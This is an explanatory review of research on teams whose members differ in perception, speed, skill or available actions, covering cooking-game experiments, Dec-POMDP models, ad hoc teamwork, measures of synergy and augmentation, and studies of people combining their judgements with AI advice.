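# Teamwork between agents with very unequal abilities and different available actions

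## What makes a team strongly asymmetric, and how is its success measured?

Strongly asymmetric teamwork is cooperation between agents that work toward the same result but differ widely in what they perceive, how fast they work, how well they perform or what they can do. In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a program. Planning researchers, roboticists, psychologists and people who train game-playing software have all studied such teams, but they don't share a common vocabulary. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams into five types of team, which differ enough that a finding about one type may not apply to another.

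*To Teach or not to Teach?* (Stone and Kraus, 2010) describes a simple hypothetical team of two robots that try to collect as many aluminium cans as possible from beaches. The old robot can work on two beaches and goes to whichever has yielded more cans per trip so far. Nobody can reprogram it any longer. The new robot can also reach a third beach, the richest of the three, and can read a municipal website that predicts how busy each beach will be. The new robot is the stronger partner and the old one the weaker partner, meaning only that the new robot performs better at this task.

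### Four differences between partners

Much of the research on such teams uses Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version for experiments. It has two cooks on a grid. At each time step, each cook can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with whatever it faces, for instance to pick up an onion or put one on a counter. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot and wait 20 time steps. A cook must then put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns both players 20 points.

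The five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks easily collide, and in Coordination Ring they must get around each other on a loop. Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook closer to a different part of the work. Forced Coordination divides the kitchen so that neither cook can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit one cook could do everything, but passing onions across the counter saves a long walk.

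In the original game, both cooks see everything. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler et al., 2025) limits how far each cook can see, and the two may have different information. In one kitchen, which *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses as a test, only one cook sees the recipe. The other must infer the dish from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot.

When a program and a person play a cooking game together, the program can choose its moves far faster than the person can press keys. If each player acts whenever it is ready, the team's score may reflect little more than the program's speed. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes a remedy in which both players move at the same time, so that the score depends more on how well they work together.

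Partners may also differ in competence even when they see the same things, take the same time and have the same choices. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which an AI system judged correctly whether hotel reviews were fake 73% of the time, compared with 55% for people. When the same researchers ran the same design with photographs of birds, the AI system again scored 73% but people scored 81%, so which partner was stronger depended on the task.

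The last difference is in the action space, the set of actions an agent can take. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) contains 100,000 household tasks for a simulated robot and a human partner. Some include steps the robot cannot do. For example, it can put dishes on a shelf but cannot wash them.

Teammates can differ in their abilities and available actions while sharing the same goal. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies agents whose goals differ. One gains from collecting apples and another from collecting oranges, so each must first decide whether to cooperate at all. Partners who share a reward can skip that decision, but an onlooker may still mistake inability for preference. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives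 the example of a household robot whose human partner keeps leaving the bulky objects to it. The person may like to divide the work that way or may be unable to lift them, and the robot's plans for the next chore should depend on which it is.

### A model of the team

The standard mathematical model of a team whose agents share one reward but observe the world separately is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version in Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each agent chooses an action at each step using only its own observations. The world then moves to a new state, each agent receives a new observation, and the team receives a single reward. If each agent has a separate reward instead, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, which Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas need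 for their apples-and-oranges example.

Telephone support is a good example of a strongly asymmetric team. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a set of test tasks in which one language model acts as a support agent and another plays a customer with a problem such as no mobile data. The agent can open the account records, but only the customer can change the phone's settings.

| Part of the Dec-POMDP | What it specifies | In the phone-support case |
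|---|---|---|
| Agents | Who is on the team | The support agent and the customer |
| States | Everything that is true at a given moment, with probabilities for the starting state | The account records, the phone's status and the conversation so far |
| Actions, one set per agent | What each member can do | Support agent: look up a customer, enable roaming on a line. Customer: switch airplane mode on or off. Both: send a message |
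| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | Switching airplane mode changes the phone's status |
| Observations, one set per agent | What each member can perceive | Support agent: records and the customer's messages. Customer: the phone's display and the support agent's messages |
| Observation function | The probability of each set of observations, given the actions and the new state | The result of a look-up reaches only the member who made it |
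| Reward function | One number for the whole team | Between 0 and 1, according to whether the phone works in the end |

Amato's definition also includes a horizon (the number of steps until the end) and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Most uses need only one of the two. In the phone-support version, unlike in the general scheme, the two members take turns.

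A gap in perception is a difference between the members' observations, and a gap in available actions is a difference between their action sets. A gap in competence can appear in the transition function, when the same action succeeds for one partner and fails for the other, or in the choices a partner makes. A gap in speed is more awkward to represent because every agent in the model acts once per step, so a slow partner has to be modeled as one that does nothing on most steps.

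In a Dec-POMDP, an agent's policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of its own actions and observations, and a joint policy is one such rule for each member of the team. Good joint policies are very hard to find because each agent sees only part of the state. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent has 128 deterministic policies for a task of three steps and 32,768 for a task of four. A team of two has more than a billion joint policies at four steps. If every agent could see the full state, a policy would need only one action for each state.

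### Partners one cannot train with

Someone who designs the whole team can at least search for the members' policies together. Ad hoc teamwork is the case where that is impossible. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, characterise it by three assumptions:

- **No prior coordination.** The partners have had no chance to agree on roles or train together.
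- **No control over teammates.** The designer controls one agent, the learner. Its actions may influence what the others do, but it cannot change their policies or the way they communicate.
- **A common objective.** Members may have aims of their own as long as these do not conflict with the shared one.

Their example is a drop-in football match among strangers, where a player can notice that a teammate is fast and play to that strength, but cannot train the team before kick-off. The old can-collecting robot is a stricter case, since its behaviour is fixed and its partner must adapt to it.

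The best response to a partner's policy is the policy that scores highest alongside it. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse where a company controls one robot and the others run other firms' software. The company's robot should speed up to deliver more packages when it works next to a cautious robot, but slow down to avoid a crash when it works next to a reckless one. If the partner's policy is fixed and known, finding the best response is an ordinary single-agent problem, because the partner is effectively part of the environment.

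Self-play trains an agent by having it play with or against copies of itself, so it learns to respond well to its own habits. This has produced programs that compete with human experts at Go and other contests, but Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why the success need not extend to teamwork. In the competitive game, the program picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it picks the branch worth 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but the partner blunders and both get 1, the worst result available. The program benefits from an opponent's mistakes but is hurt by a partner's, especially when it has planned on the partner making none. In most of the kitchens, agents trained by self-play scored worse with people than agents trained alongside a model of human play.

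The same problem affects the easiest way to predict a partner, which is for an agent to run its own policy on the partner's situation. Tisnikar and colleagues point out that this assumes equal capabilities and equal policies. In a Dec-POMDP, a policy maps an agent's own observations to its own actions, and the partner may have neither. If the new can-collecting robot predicted the old one this way, it would expect the old robot to choose the third beach because of a forecast, but the old robot can neither read the forecast nor reach that beach.

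Unequal skill alone can cause the same error, even when both partners have the same available actions. Carroll and colleagues describe a scene in Overcooked where one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. Given the layout, the quickest plan is for the person to add the onion and the program to serve the soup, but the person seems to be going for a plate. A program that assumes an optimal partner will predict that the person is about to turn back for the onion. It therefore keeps heading for a plate too, and both end up fetching one when only one soup is ready.

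### Two baselines

A team's score means little until one knows what its members could have done alone. Three differences carry most of the information:

- **Augmentation** is the team's score minus the score of the person working alone.
- **Synergy** is the team's score minus the score of its better member working alone.
- **The weaker partner's contribution** is the team's score minus the score of the stronger partner working alone.

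Suppose that in one session a robot alone makes 12 soups, a person alone makes 5, and the two together make 10. Augmentation is 10 − 5 = +5 and synergy is 10 − 12 = −2. The weaker partner's contribution is also −2, because in a team of two both measures subtract the stronger partner's solo score from the team's score. The robot helps the person a great deal, but if the only goal is to make more soup, the robot should work alone.

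Zero synergy is a modest target for work whose output can be added up. The two cooks could make 17 soups at separate stoves without getting in each other's way, 7 more than they made together. Judgements do not add up like soups, so the natural comparison for them is the better member alone. In the experiments with reviews and birds, people and the AI system together scored 69% on the reviews, an augmentation of 14 points and a synergy of −4. On the birds they scored 90%, and both measures were +9 because the person was the better member.

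The overall result for human-AI teams also depends on the baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. Average augmentation was +0.53 and average synergy was −0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons included a score for the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people but not whether people help the AI, and the experiments that tested the AI alone may not be typical. Augmentation is still the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues noted in their earlier study.

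### Optional and necessary partners

Both measures presuppose that at least one member can attempt the task alone. In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) say that a solvable task requires cooperation when no single agent in the team could complete it. For example, a parcel bound for a house in another city needs both a plane and a truck, because the truck cannot fly and the plane cannot deliver to a street address. If the parcel stays in one city, the truck is enough, even though the two vehicles still have unequal abilities. Cooperation can also be required for other reasons. Two trucks that differ only in their fuel must both set out if two parcels go to different places down one-way roads, because neither truck can come back for the second parcel. Hughes and Habli similarly distinguish functional roles, which members cannot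 swap, from divisional roles, where each member could do every part.

In a team of two, it can be that only one member needs the other. The household robot needs a person to wash the dishes, but the person can do the whole job alone. When Chang and colleagues paired people with a robot controlled by 2024 language models, the pairs took about 1.1 times as many steps as a person working alone. Two people were faster than one, so a second worker could have helped.

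A team can score well despite a bad teammate if the task doesn't require both members. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) contrast Forced Coordination, where both cooks must take part, with Counter Circuit, where a person can make up for an idle program and the score may be much the same. They therefore count how often one cook's action makes the other's possible, such as when one leaves an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. This counts only if the onion ends up in a served soup, and passing an object back and forth adds nothing to the count.

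Synergy is too easy to achieve when a task needs both partners, because each scores zero alone and any success counts as synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues left such tasks out of their 2024 analysis. A partner can also be necessary because of what they know. For example, a customer whose phone is in airplane mode controls the only setting that needs changing and would pass Zhang and Kambhampati's test for managing alone, but does not know which setting it is.

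A more informative comparison for these tasks is with a super agent, Zhang and Kambhampati's term for an imaginary agent with the abilities of the whole team. Barres and colleagues tested something close to this by giving one model both the support agent's tools and the customer's. Models solved more of the tasks this way than when they had to guide a customer. The difference between the two scores is the performance lost by dividing the tools and information between two partners who have to talk.

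## When does a team judge better than its better member?

When two people disagree about which of two answers is correct, one of them is right. A pair can therefore beat its better member only by siding with the weaker member when the weaker member is right. A pair may fall short because the weaker member has nothing to add, in which case the stronger member should work alone. It may also fall short because the weaker member has something to add but the pair gives it too much or too little weight, in which case a better way of combining the two judgements would help.

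### What two observers can share

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied pairs of people doing a simple visual task. Both members of a pair saw two displays, one after the other, each showing six striped patches in a circle for 85 milliseconds. In one of the displays, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately decided which display contained the odd patch. The two then compared answers, and if they disagreed, they talked until they settled on one.

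The researchers measured how well each observer saw by plotting how often that person chose the second display against the true difference in contrast. The slope of the resulting S-shaped curve is the observer's sensitivity, s. The steeper the slope, the smaller the difference in contrast needed for reliable answers. The pair's joint answers also have a slope, so the pair and its members can be compared on the same scale.

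How steep the joint slope can get depends on what the two tell each other. Bahrami and colleagues compared four models:

- **Coin flip.** The two share only their choices and settle disagreements by chance.
- **Behaviour and feedback.** They share only their choices, but learn from the results which of them is more accurate and then follow that person.
- **Weighted confidence sharing.** Each also conveys how confident they are on this particular trial.
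- **Direct signal sharing.** Each conveys the contrast they perceived and, separately, how reliable their perception is.

Each model sets an upper limit on the pair's sensitivity:

| Model | Joint sensitivity | Observers with 1 and 1 | Observers with 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Behaviour and feedback | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted confidence sharing | (s₁ + s₂) / √2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
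| Direct signal sharing | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

The formula for confidence sharing comes from a model of noisy perception. Suppose the true difference in contrast is d. Each observer perceives d plus independent random noise with their own standard deviation σ, and we can choose units so that the observer's sensitivity, s, is 1/σ. An observer's confidence depends on the perceived difference divided by σ, which we can call the observer's score. Each score has an average of s × d and a standard deviation of 1. The pair adds the two scores and picks whichever display the sum favours. The sum has an average of (s₁ + s₂) × d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent noises add. The pair's joint sensitivity is therefore (s₁ + s₂) / √2.

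Now let s₁ be the better observer. The pair beats that observer only if (s₁ + s₂) / √2 is greater than s₁. Dividing both sides by s₁ and rearranging gives

s₂ / s₁ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

If the weaker member's sensitivity is less than about 41% of the stronger member's, the pair does worse than the stronger member alone, even when both report their confidence accurately. For example, if their sensitivities are 1 and 0.3, the pair's sensitivity is (1 + 0.3) / √2, or about 0.92.

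The weaker observer in that example has useful information, because the same two people would reach 1.04 if they shared the signals themselves. Adding the scores gives the weaker observer's score as much weight as the stronger one's, although more of it is noise. The best weight for the weaker observer's score is 0.3, the ratio of the two sensitivities. The pair would do better than the stronger observer alone with any weight between zero and about 0.66, but not with a weight of 1.

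To weight each member's judgment correctly, the pair would need to know how reliable each member is, and a report of confidence doesn't contain that information. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes this as information being lost in transmission. The listener receives only the ratio of the perceived difference to the noise, and so cannot tell a large difference seen through a lot of noise from a small difference seen clearly.

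### The four experiments

In the first experiment, 15 pairs saw identical displays, and in every pair the weaker member had more than half the sensitivity of the stronger one. The pairs did significantly better than their better members. This result rules out the first two models, in which a pair can at most match its better member. It doesn't distinguish between the other two, which make almost the same prediction for partners of similar ability.

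The second experiment was designed to distinguish the confidence model from direct signal sharing. On randomly chosen trials, the researchers added visual noise to one person's display, to both or to neither, without telling the 11 pairs. When both members had the same amount of noise, the pairs again beat their better members. When only one had the extra noise, the pairs did not, and most pairs with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse than the better member. The confidence model predicts that the pair's sensitivity, divided by the better member's, rises with the sensitivity ratio along a line with slope 0.71 and intercept 0.71. The measured line had slope 0.60 and intercept 0.74. Direct signal sharing predicted that unequal pairs would do better than they did.

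The other two experiments separated talking from feedback. In the third, the members of 14 pairs could see each other's choices but could not discuss them. When they disagreed, the computer picked one at random to make the final decision, and both then learned the correct answer. These pairs did no better than their better members. In the fourth, 11 pairs talked as before but never learned whether they had been right, and they still beat their better members. People of similar ability therefore needed to talk about their confidence to gain from working together, but they did not need feedback.

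Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that people in the second experiment might instead have shared both the signal and its reliability, then combined them badly. The researchers never saw a pair convey the two separately, but they could not rule out this possibility.

*Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel, 2021) reports the same limit in pairs who did not speak. They settled disagreements by moving two linked handles, so each could feel how hard the other was pushing. Pairs beat their better member when their sensitivity ratio was above 0.4 and did worse than that member when it was below. They reached agreement in about 3 seconds, compared with 14 for pairs who talked. People who moved early and pushed hard usually got their way, so speed and force seem to have conveyed confidence. The 0.4 limit therefore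 doesn't depend on language, although both studies used nearly the same visual task.

### Equal votes for unequal partners

The noise in Bahrami's second experiment moved from one person to the other without warning, so the pairs had little chance to learn whom to trust. People might do better when the difference in ability is stable and they know about it.

Experiments in Denmark, Iran and China suggest that people give their own opinion and a partner's nearly equal weight, whatever the real difference in competence. Psychologists call this the equality bias. The researchers gave pairs a shared perceptual task, estimated how much weight each person gave to the partner's opinion relative to their own, and compared this with the best possible weighting. Both members gave the weaker member's opinion too much weight. The bias persisted when the researchers gave pairs explicit feedback about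 the gap in competence, and when pairs could earn money for joint accuracy.

*Making better decisions in groups* adds that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which further hides differences in ability. The review suggests they may do this to avoid conflict or to spread responsibility for difficult decisions. Neither motive has much to do with accuracy, which may be why paying for accuracy didn't help.

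All of this is evidence for bad weighting. In these tasks, each person's errors come largely from noise that their partner doesn't share, so even a poor observer has some information that the better one lacks. Evidence for the other explanation has to come from tasks where partners tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the weaker partner has nothing to add

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) shows how the gain from combining two judges depends on the gap in their accuracy and the correlation between their errors. Each judge, human or machine, scores every possible label. The correct label gets a higher score on average, but both judges' scores contain noise, which may be correlated. A statistical model then combines the two sets of scores, taking into account how reliable each judge is.

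Let k be the weaker judge's signal strength as a fraction of the stronger one's, and let ρ be the correlation between their noise. If both have the same amount of noise, the formula of Steyvers and colleagues implies that the combined signal strength, divided by that of the stronger judge alone, is

√(1 + (k − ρ)² / (1 − ρ²)).

When the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and this becomes √(1 + k²), the same as for direct signal sharing. When ρ equals k, the expression is exactly 1, so the weaker judge adds nothing, however the scores are combined. For a judge with 30% of the stronger one's signal, this happens at a correlation of 0.3. A judge with 80% of the stronger one's signal raises the combined strength by about 12% at a correlation of 0.33, but by less than 1% at 0.71.

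When the correlation is higher than k, the team again does slightly better than its better member. The weaker judge's scores then mainly measure the noise both judges share, which the model can subtract from the stronger judge's scores. Two people are unlikely to manage this by talking, because it requires a calculation with known weights.

To test the theory, Steyvers and colleagues collected about 29,000 classifications from 145 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, oven and bicycle. Five image-recognition programs did the same task. The correlation between a person and a program was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. On some pictures, all six human judges were right while at least four of the five programs were wrong, and the reverse also happened.

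The study required a mixed pair to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of programs, which is a stricter standard than beating the better single member. This standard suits someone who already has one judge and is deciding what kind to add. Mixed pairs met it only when the person and program were fairly close in accuracy. The researchers' prediction used correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two programs. At those values, their formula requires a weaker person to have about 72% of the program's signal strength, and a weaker program to have about 79% of the person's. Even if people and programs made entirely unrelated errors, the weaker one would need between 40% and 50% of the stronger one's signal strength.

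Confidence mattered here too. On the least distorted pictures, the mixed pairs were right 93.3% of the time when the model used both members' confidence and corrected for their typical errors, and 89.5% when it used only their choices. The difference was larger on the most distorted pictures, 74.8% against 63.6%.

### People who take advice from AI

In most experiments with people and AI, a person sees the AI system's answer and then decides. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments tested earlier AI systems, most of them built for one narrow task. On average, the person and AI together did better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

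The average combines two opposite results. In experiments where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. That would explain why the experiments with hotel reviews and birds had opposite results.

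The split is also hard to interpret because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. The stronger member therefore nearly always decided when the person was stronger, but rarely when the AI was. The pooled figures cannot show whether a large gap in ability harms a team or whether leaving the decision to the weaker member does.

A weaker person can easily avoid the loss by accepting the AI's answer every time. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this alone would improve on what people achieve unaided. It also raises the question of why a person should take part at all, except for legal or ethical reasons.

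Researchers have worked hard to help people choose when to follow AI by showing them the system's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Neither made a significant difference in the 106 experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that participants had little chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no information about which answers had been correct. Only 10 of the papers included conditions that gave people the correct answer after each case.

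| Condition | Comparisons | Average synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern makes sense if an explanation helps only people who can check it against results, but the evidence is thin. The positive figures could easily be zero, and the last row is based on 24 comparisons. No study in the set varied only the feedback, so the studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. The equality bias is also evidence against the idea, since explicit feedback did not remove it. Being told about an overall gap may help less than seeing, case by case, where an adviser goes wrong. In three studies that published results for each trial, Berger, Burton and colleagues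 found that people came to follow a more accurate AI over time, as long as the task gave them informative signals.

### Making things together

Vaccaro and colleagues found a loss of 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a set of options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks where they created something. The gain rested on 34 comparisons and was not clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. The researchers suggest that teams do better at creative work because it contains a lot of routine filling-in, which AI can take over while the person supplies the ideas.

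Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran a much larger experiment on this kind of work. In October 2024 they had 2,234 people create advertisements for a think tank's annual report, either with another person or with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Partners shared a workspace and chat window for 40 minutes. The agent could write and edit text, choose pictures and generate new ones. The researchers did not tell participants in advance whether their partner was human, but 94.5% of those working with the agent guessed correctly.

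People working with the agent submitted 50% more advertisements per person. Other participants rated the text of these 0.33 points higher and the pictures 0.13 points lower on a seven-point scale. Ju and Aral ran a sample on the social network X, where the advertisements appeared almost five million times, and those from the two kinds of team did about equally well.

The experiment cannot measure synergy because nobody tested the agent alone. The agent could do everything a person could except submit an advertisement, so it could not have completed the job alone in this workspace. The experiment cannot measure augmentation either, because it had no group of people working alone. The 50% figure is per human worker, and a pair of people has two workers while a team with an agent has one. Per team, the pairs of people submitted more advertisements. The result shows what happens when an agent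 replaces a human partner, but not whether GPT-4o would have written better text without the person, or whether the person's choice of pictures made a campaign succeed that would have failed with the agent's choice.

### What happens when they disagree

There is better evidence on what goes wrong with judgements. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) collected ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. Every case had two possible answers. They compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

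The accuracy of an advised person depends on four numbers. Let p be the person's accuracy alone and q the AI's. Let H be the share of correct advice that the person adopts when it contradicts their own answer, and F the share of wrong advice that they adopt in the same situation. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, the team's accuracy is

pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH.

The first term covers cases where both are right, the second those where the person correctly rejects bad advice, and the third those where the person correctly gives in. Subtracting q gives the condition for beating the AI alone:

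p(1 − q)(1 − F) > (1 − p)q(1 − H).

For the team to beat the AI, the person must be right more often than wrong when they reject its advice. This gets much harder as the gap in ability grows. In one of the datasets, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If their errors were independent, only the person would be right in about 7 cases out of 100, and only the AI in about 43. Even someone who rejected all the bad advice would have to accept at least 84% of the good advice to beat the AI.

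People came nowhere near that. Across the ten datasets, they adopted 34% of the correct advice that contradicted their own answer, and 20% of the wrong advice. Person and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in about 21 cases out of every 100, and the person in about 13. Multiplying these figures out gives a rough comparison of four ways to settle the disagreements:

| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI was right (21 cases) | Right when the person was right (13 cases) | Total |
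|---|---|---|---|
| The advised person | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Always the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| A second, independent person | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| A perfect judge of advice | 21 | 13 | 34 |

The last row shows that in 13 of every 100 cases, people were right where the AI was wrong. So the loss in these tasks comes from how people weighted the AI's advice against their own judgment. Berger, Analytis and colleagues separate two faults: people took too little advice in general, and they were poor at telling good advice from bad. With the hotel reviews, accepting more advice would have been enough to match the version with a tie-breaker. With a set of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, people already took about the right amount of advice, and only a much better ability to tell good advice from bad would have helped.

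The version with a tie-breaker beat advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points when pooled. Nobody had to judge the AI, because the second person only had to judge the case. But the rough totals above suggest that on average it did about as well as the AI alone. It also needed a second person in between 22% and 49% of cases, and it was more likely than an advised person to approve the AI's mistakes, because independent people often made the same ones.

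The ten datasets also cast some doubt on the idea that people who are better at a task are better at using advice. The researchers divided people into high, middle and low performers and found no systematic differences in how the groups used advice. They concluded that people don't adapt their use of advice to their own ability. This resembles the equality bias, in which the weaker partner's view also gets too much weight.

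### Combining judgements without a conversation

If people are bad at weighting advice, a formula could do it for them. The clearest success so far is in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that used more than 2,100 short written patient descriptions with known correct diagnoses. The researchers simulated groups by combining diagnoses from medical professionals with those of five AI models. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians. Groups with both people and AI were even more accurate, and adding one AI model to a human group, or one person to an AI group, substantially improved accuracy.

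These groups gained even though the AI was stronger than most of their human members, because people often knew the diagnosis when the models failed. The gain was largest for open-ended questions with many possible diagnoses, probably because two judges who err independently rarely name the same wrong disease but often give the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. Agreement on a disease is therefore strong evidence that the diagnosis is right. The cases were written descriptions, and nobody has shown the same gain with patients in a clinic.

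Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of problems in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* and found a much smaller gain. They gave 1,586 questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 members of the public. The questions covered graduate-level science, fact-finding, reading long texts and detecting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of three people was right 49.9% of the time. A routing rule then chose between the two answers to each question by comparing the model's confidence with the people's. The best rule was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, which is too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

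Both explanations apply here. People, the weaker partner, were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The actual routing captured less than a twentieth of that possible gain, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues also examined the questions on which the model was least confident. The model answered 37.7% of these correctly and unaided people 28.4%, but sending each question to whichever would get it right would have reached 53.3%, so people knew many answers that the model got wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations raised their accuracy to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On those it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3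 points, which could have been chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as people relying too much on the model, although people's accuracy did not fall on the questions the model had got wrong. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

These participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini is far from the strongest model now in use. A doctor might contribute more than a member of the public, though people would probably contribute less on most of these questions if they worked with a stronger model.

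People came closest to the model in detecting deception, where they had to judge whether an AI system was acting dishonestly. On one of the three sets of deception questions, people scored slightly higher than the model, 83.3% against 81.7%. People noticed attempts to manipulate someone, whereas the model noticed technical threats. But on all three sets, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so the routing rule had no useful signal. Another method, in which the model split each question into parts and passed the uncertain ones to people, didn't help on deception either. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

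## How can an agent learn what its partner is unable to do?

A person who leaves the heavy boxes to a household robot may be unable to lift them, may prefer not to, or may be dividing the work sensibly because the robot is stronger or closer. These explanations lead to different predictions about the next job. Someone who cannot lift heavy boxes will leave all of them. Someone who dislikes lifting them might take one if nobody else can. Someone who was dividing the work sensibly will take the next heavy box if they are closer to it than the robot is.

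According to *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*, people working in pairs reliably choose the actions that take the least effort for the pair as a whole, even when one of them has to do more. So an agent learns very little about a person's strength from seeing them leave a box once, since they may have left it because their partner could move it more easily.

More can be learned from someone who tries and fails. In *Collaborative decision making is grounded in representations of other people's competence and effort* (Xiang, Vélez and Gershman, 2023), participants watched two contestants try to lift a box, first separately and then together. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman* (Zimmerman, 2025) describes a strength scale from 1 to 10. A contestant with a strength of 5 can lift the box with full effort, and one with a strength of 10 can lift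 it with half effort. A failed lift therefore shows only that strength times effort was below 5. The reward doubles from $10 to $20 after the first round, so a contestant who fails for $10 and succeeds for $20 was probably holding back at first. Participants in the original study seem to have reasoned about strength and effort separately. When both contestants had failed twice alone, participants still gave the pair a clear chance of succeeding together.

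The way a partner fails can also help show whether it is unable or unwilling to do something. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person stopped giving food to a chimpanzee, sometimes teasing it with the food and sometimes clumsily dropping the food on the way. The chimpanzee got nothing either way. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* reports that human infants respond differently to adults who won't help them and adults who can't. But partners who know their own limits rarely try and fail, so an observer has to work out why they didn't try.

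### Matching a partner to a known type

An older approach gives the agent a list of possible partners, called types. Each type is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. The agent starts with a probability for each type. Whenever the partner acts, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have acted that way, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

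Suppose the agent's list contains two equally likely types of partner, one who usually takes the nearest box and one who usually takes the lightest. The partner walks past a heavy box to fetch a lighter one. If the first type would do this 10% of the time and the second 90%, the agent now gives the first type a probability of 10% and the second 90%. Mirsky and colleagues identify modelling teammates as one of four main subtasks in research on ad hoc teamwork, and give classifying teammates by type as an example.

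In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) let the agent also estimate numbers within each type, such as a skill level. They tested this in a game where agents collect items from a grid. Every agent and item has a level between 0 and 1, and a group can collect an item only if the agents' levels add up to at least the item's level. For example, agents at levels 0.4 and 0.5 can together collect an item at level 0.8, which neither could collect alone.

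This method requires the designer to write all the types in advance, including the partner's true type. The agent must also know the partner's action space, although a low skill level can represent an action that is available but won't succeed. More seriously, a type describes behaviour in one task. If the next job is washing dishes, it would still be useful to know that the partner cannot lift heavy things, but the type "takes the lightest box" would not help the agent, and the designer would have to write new types.

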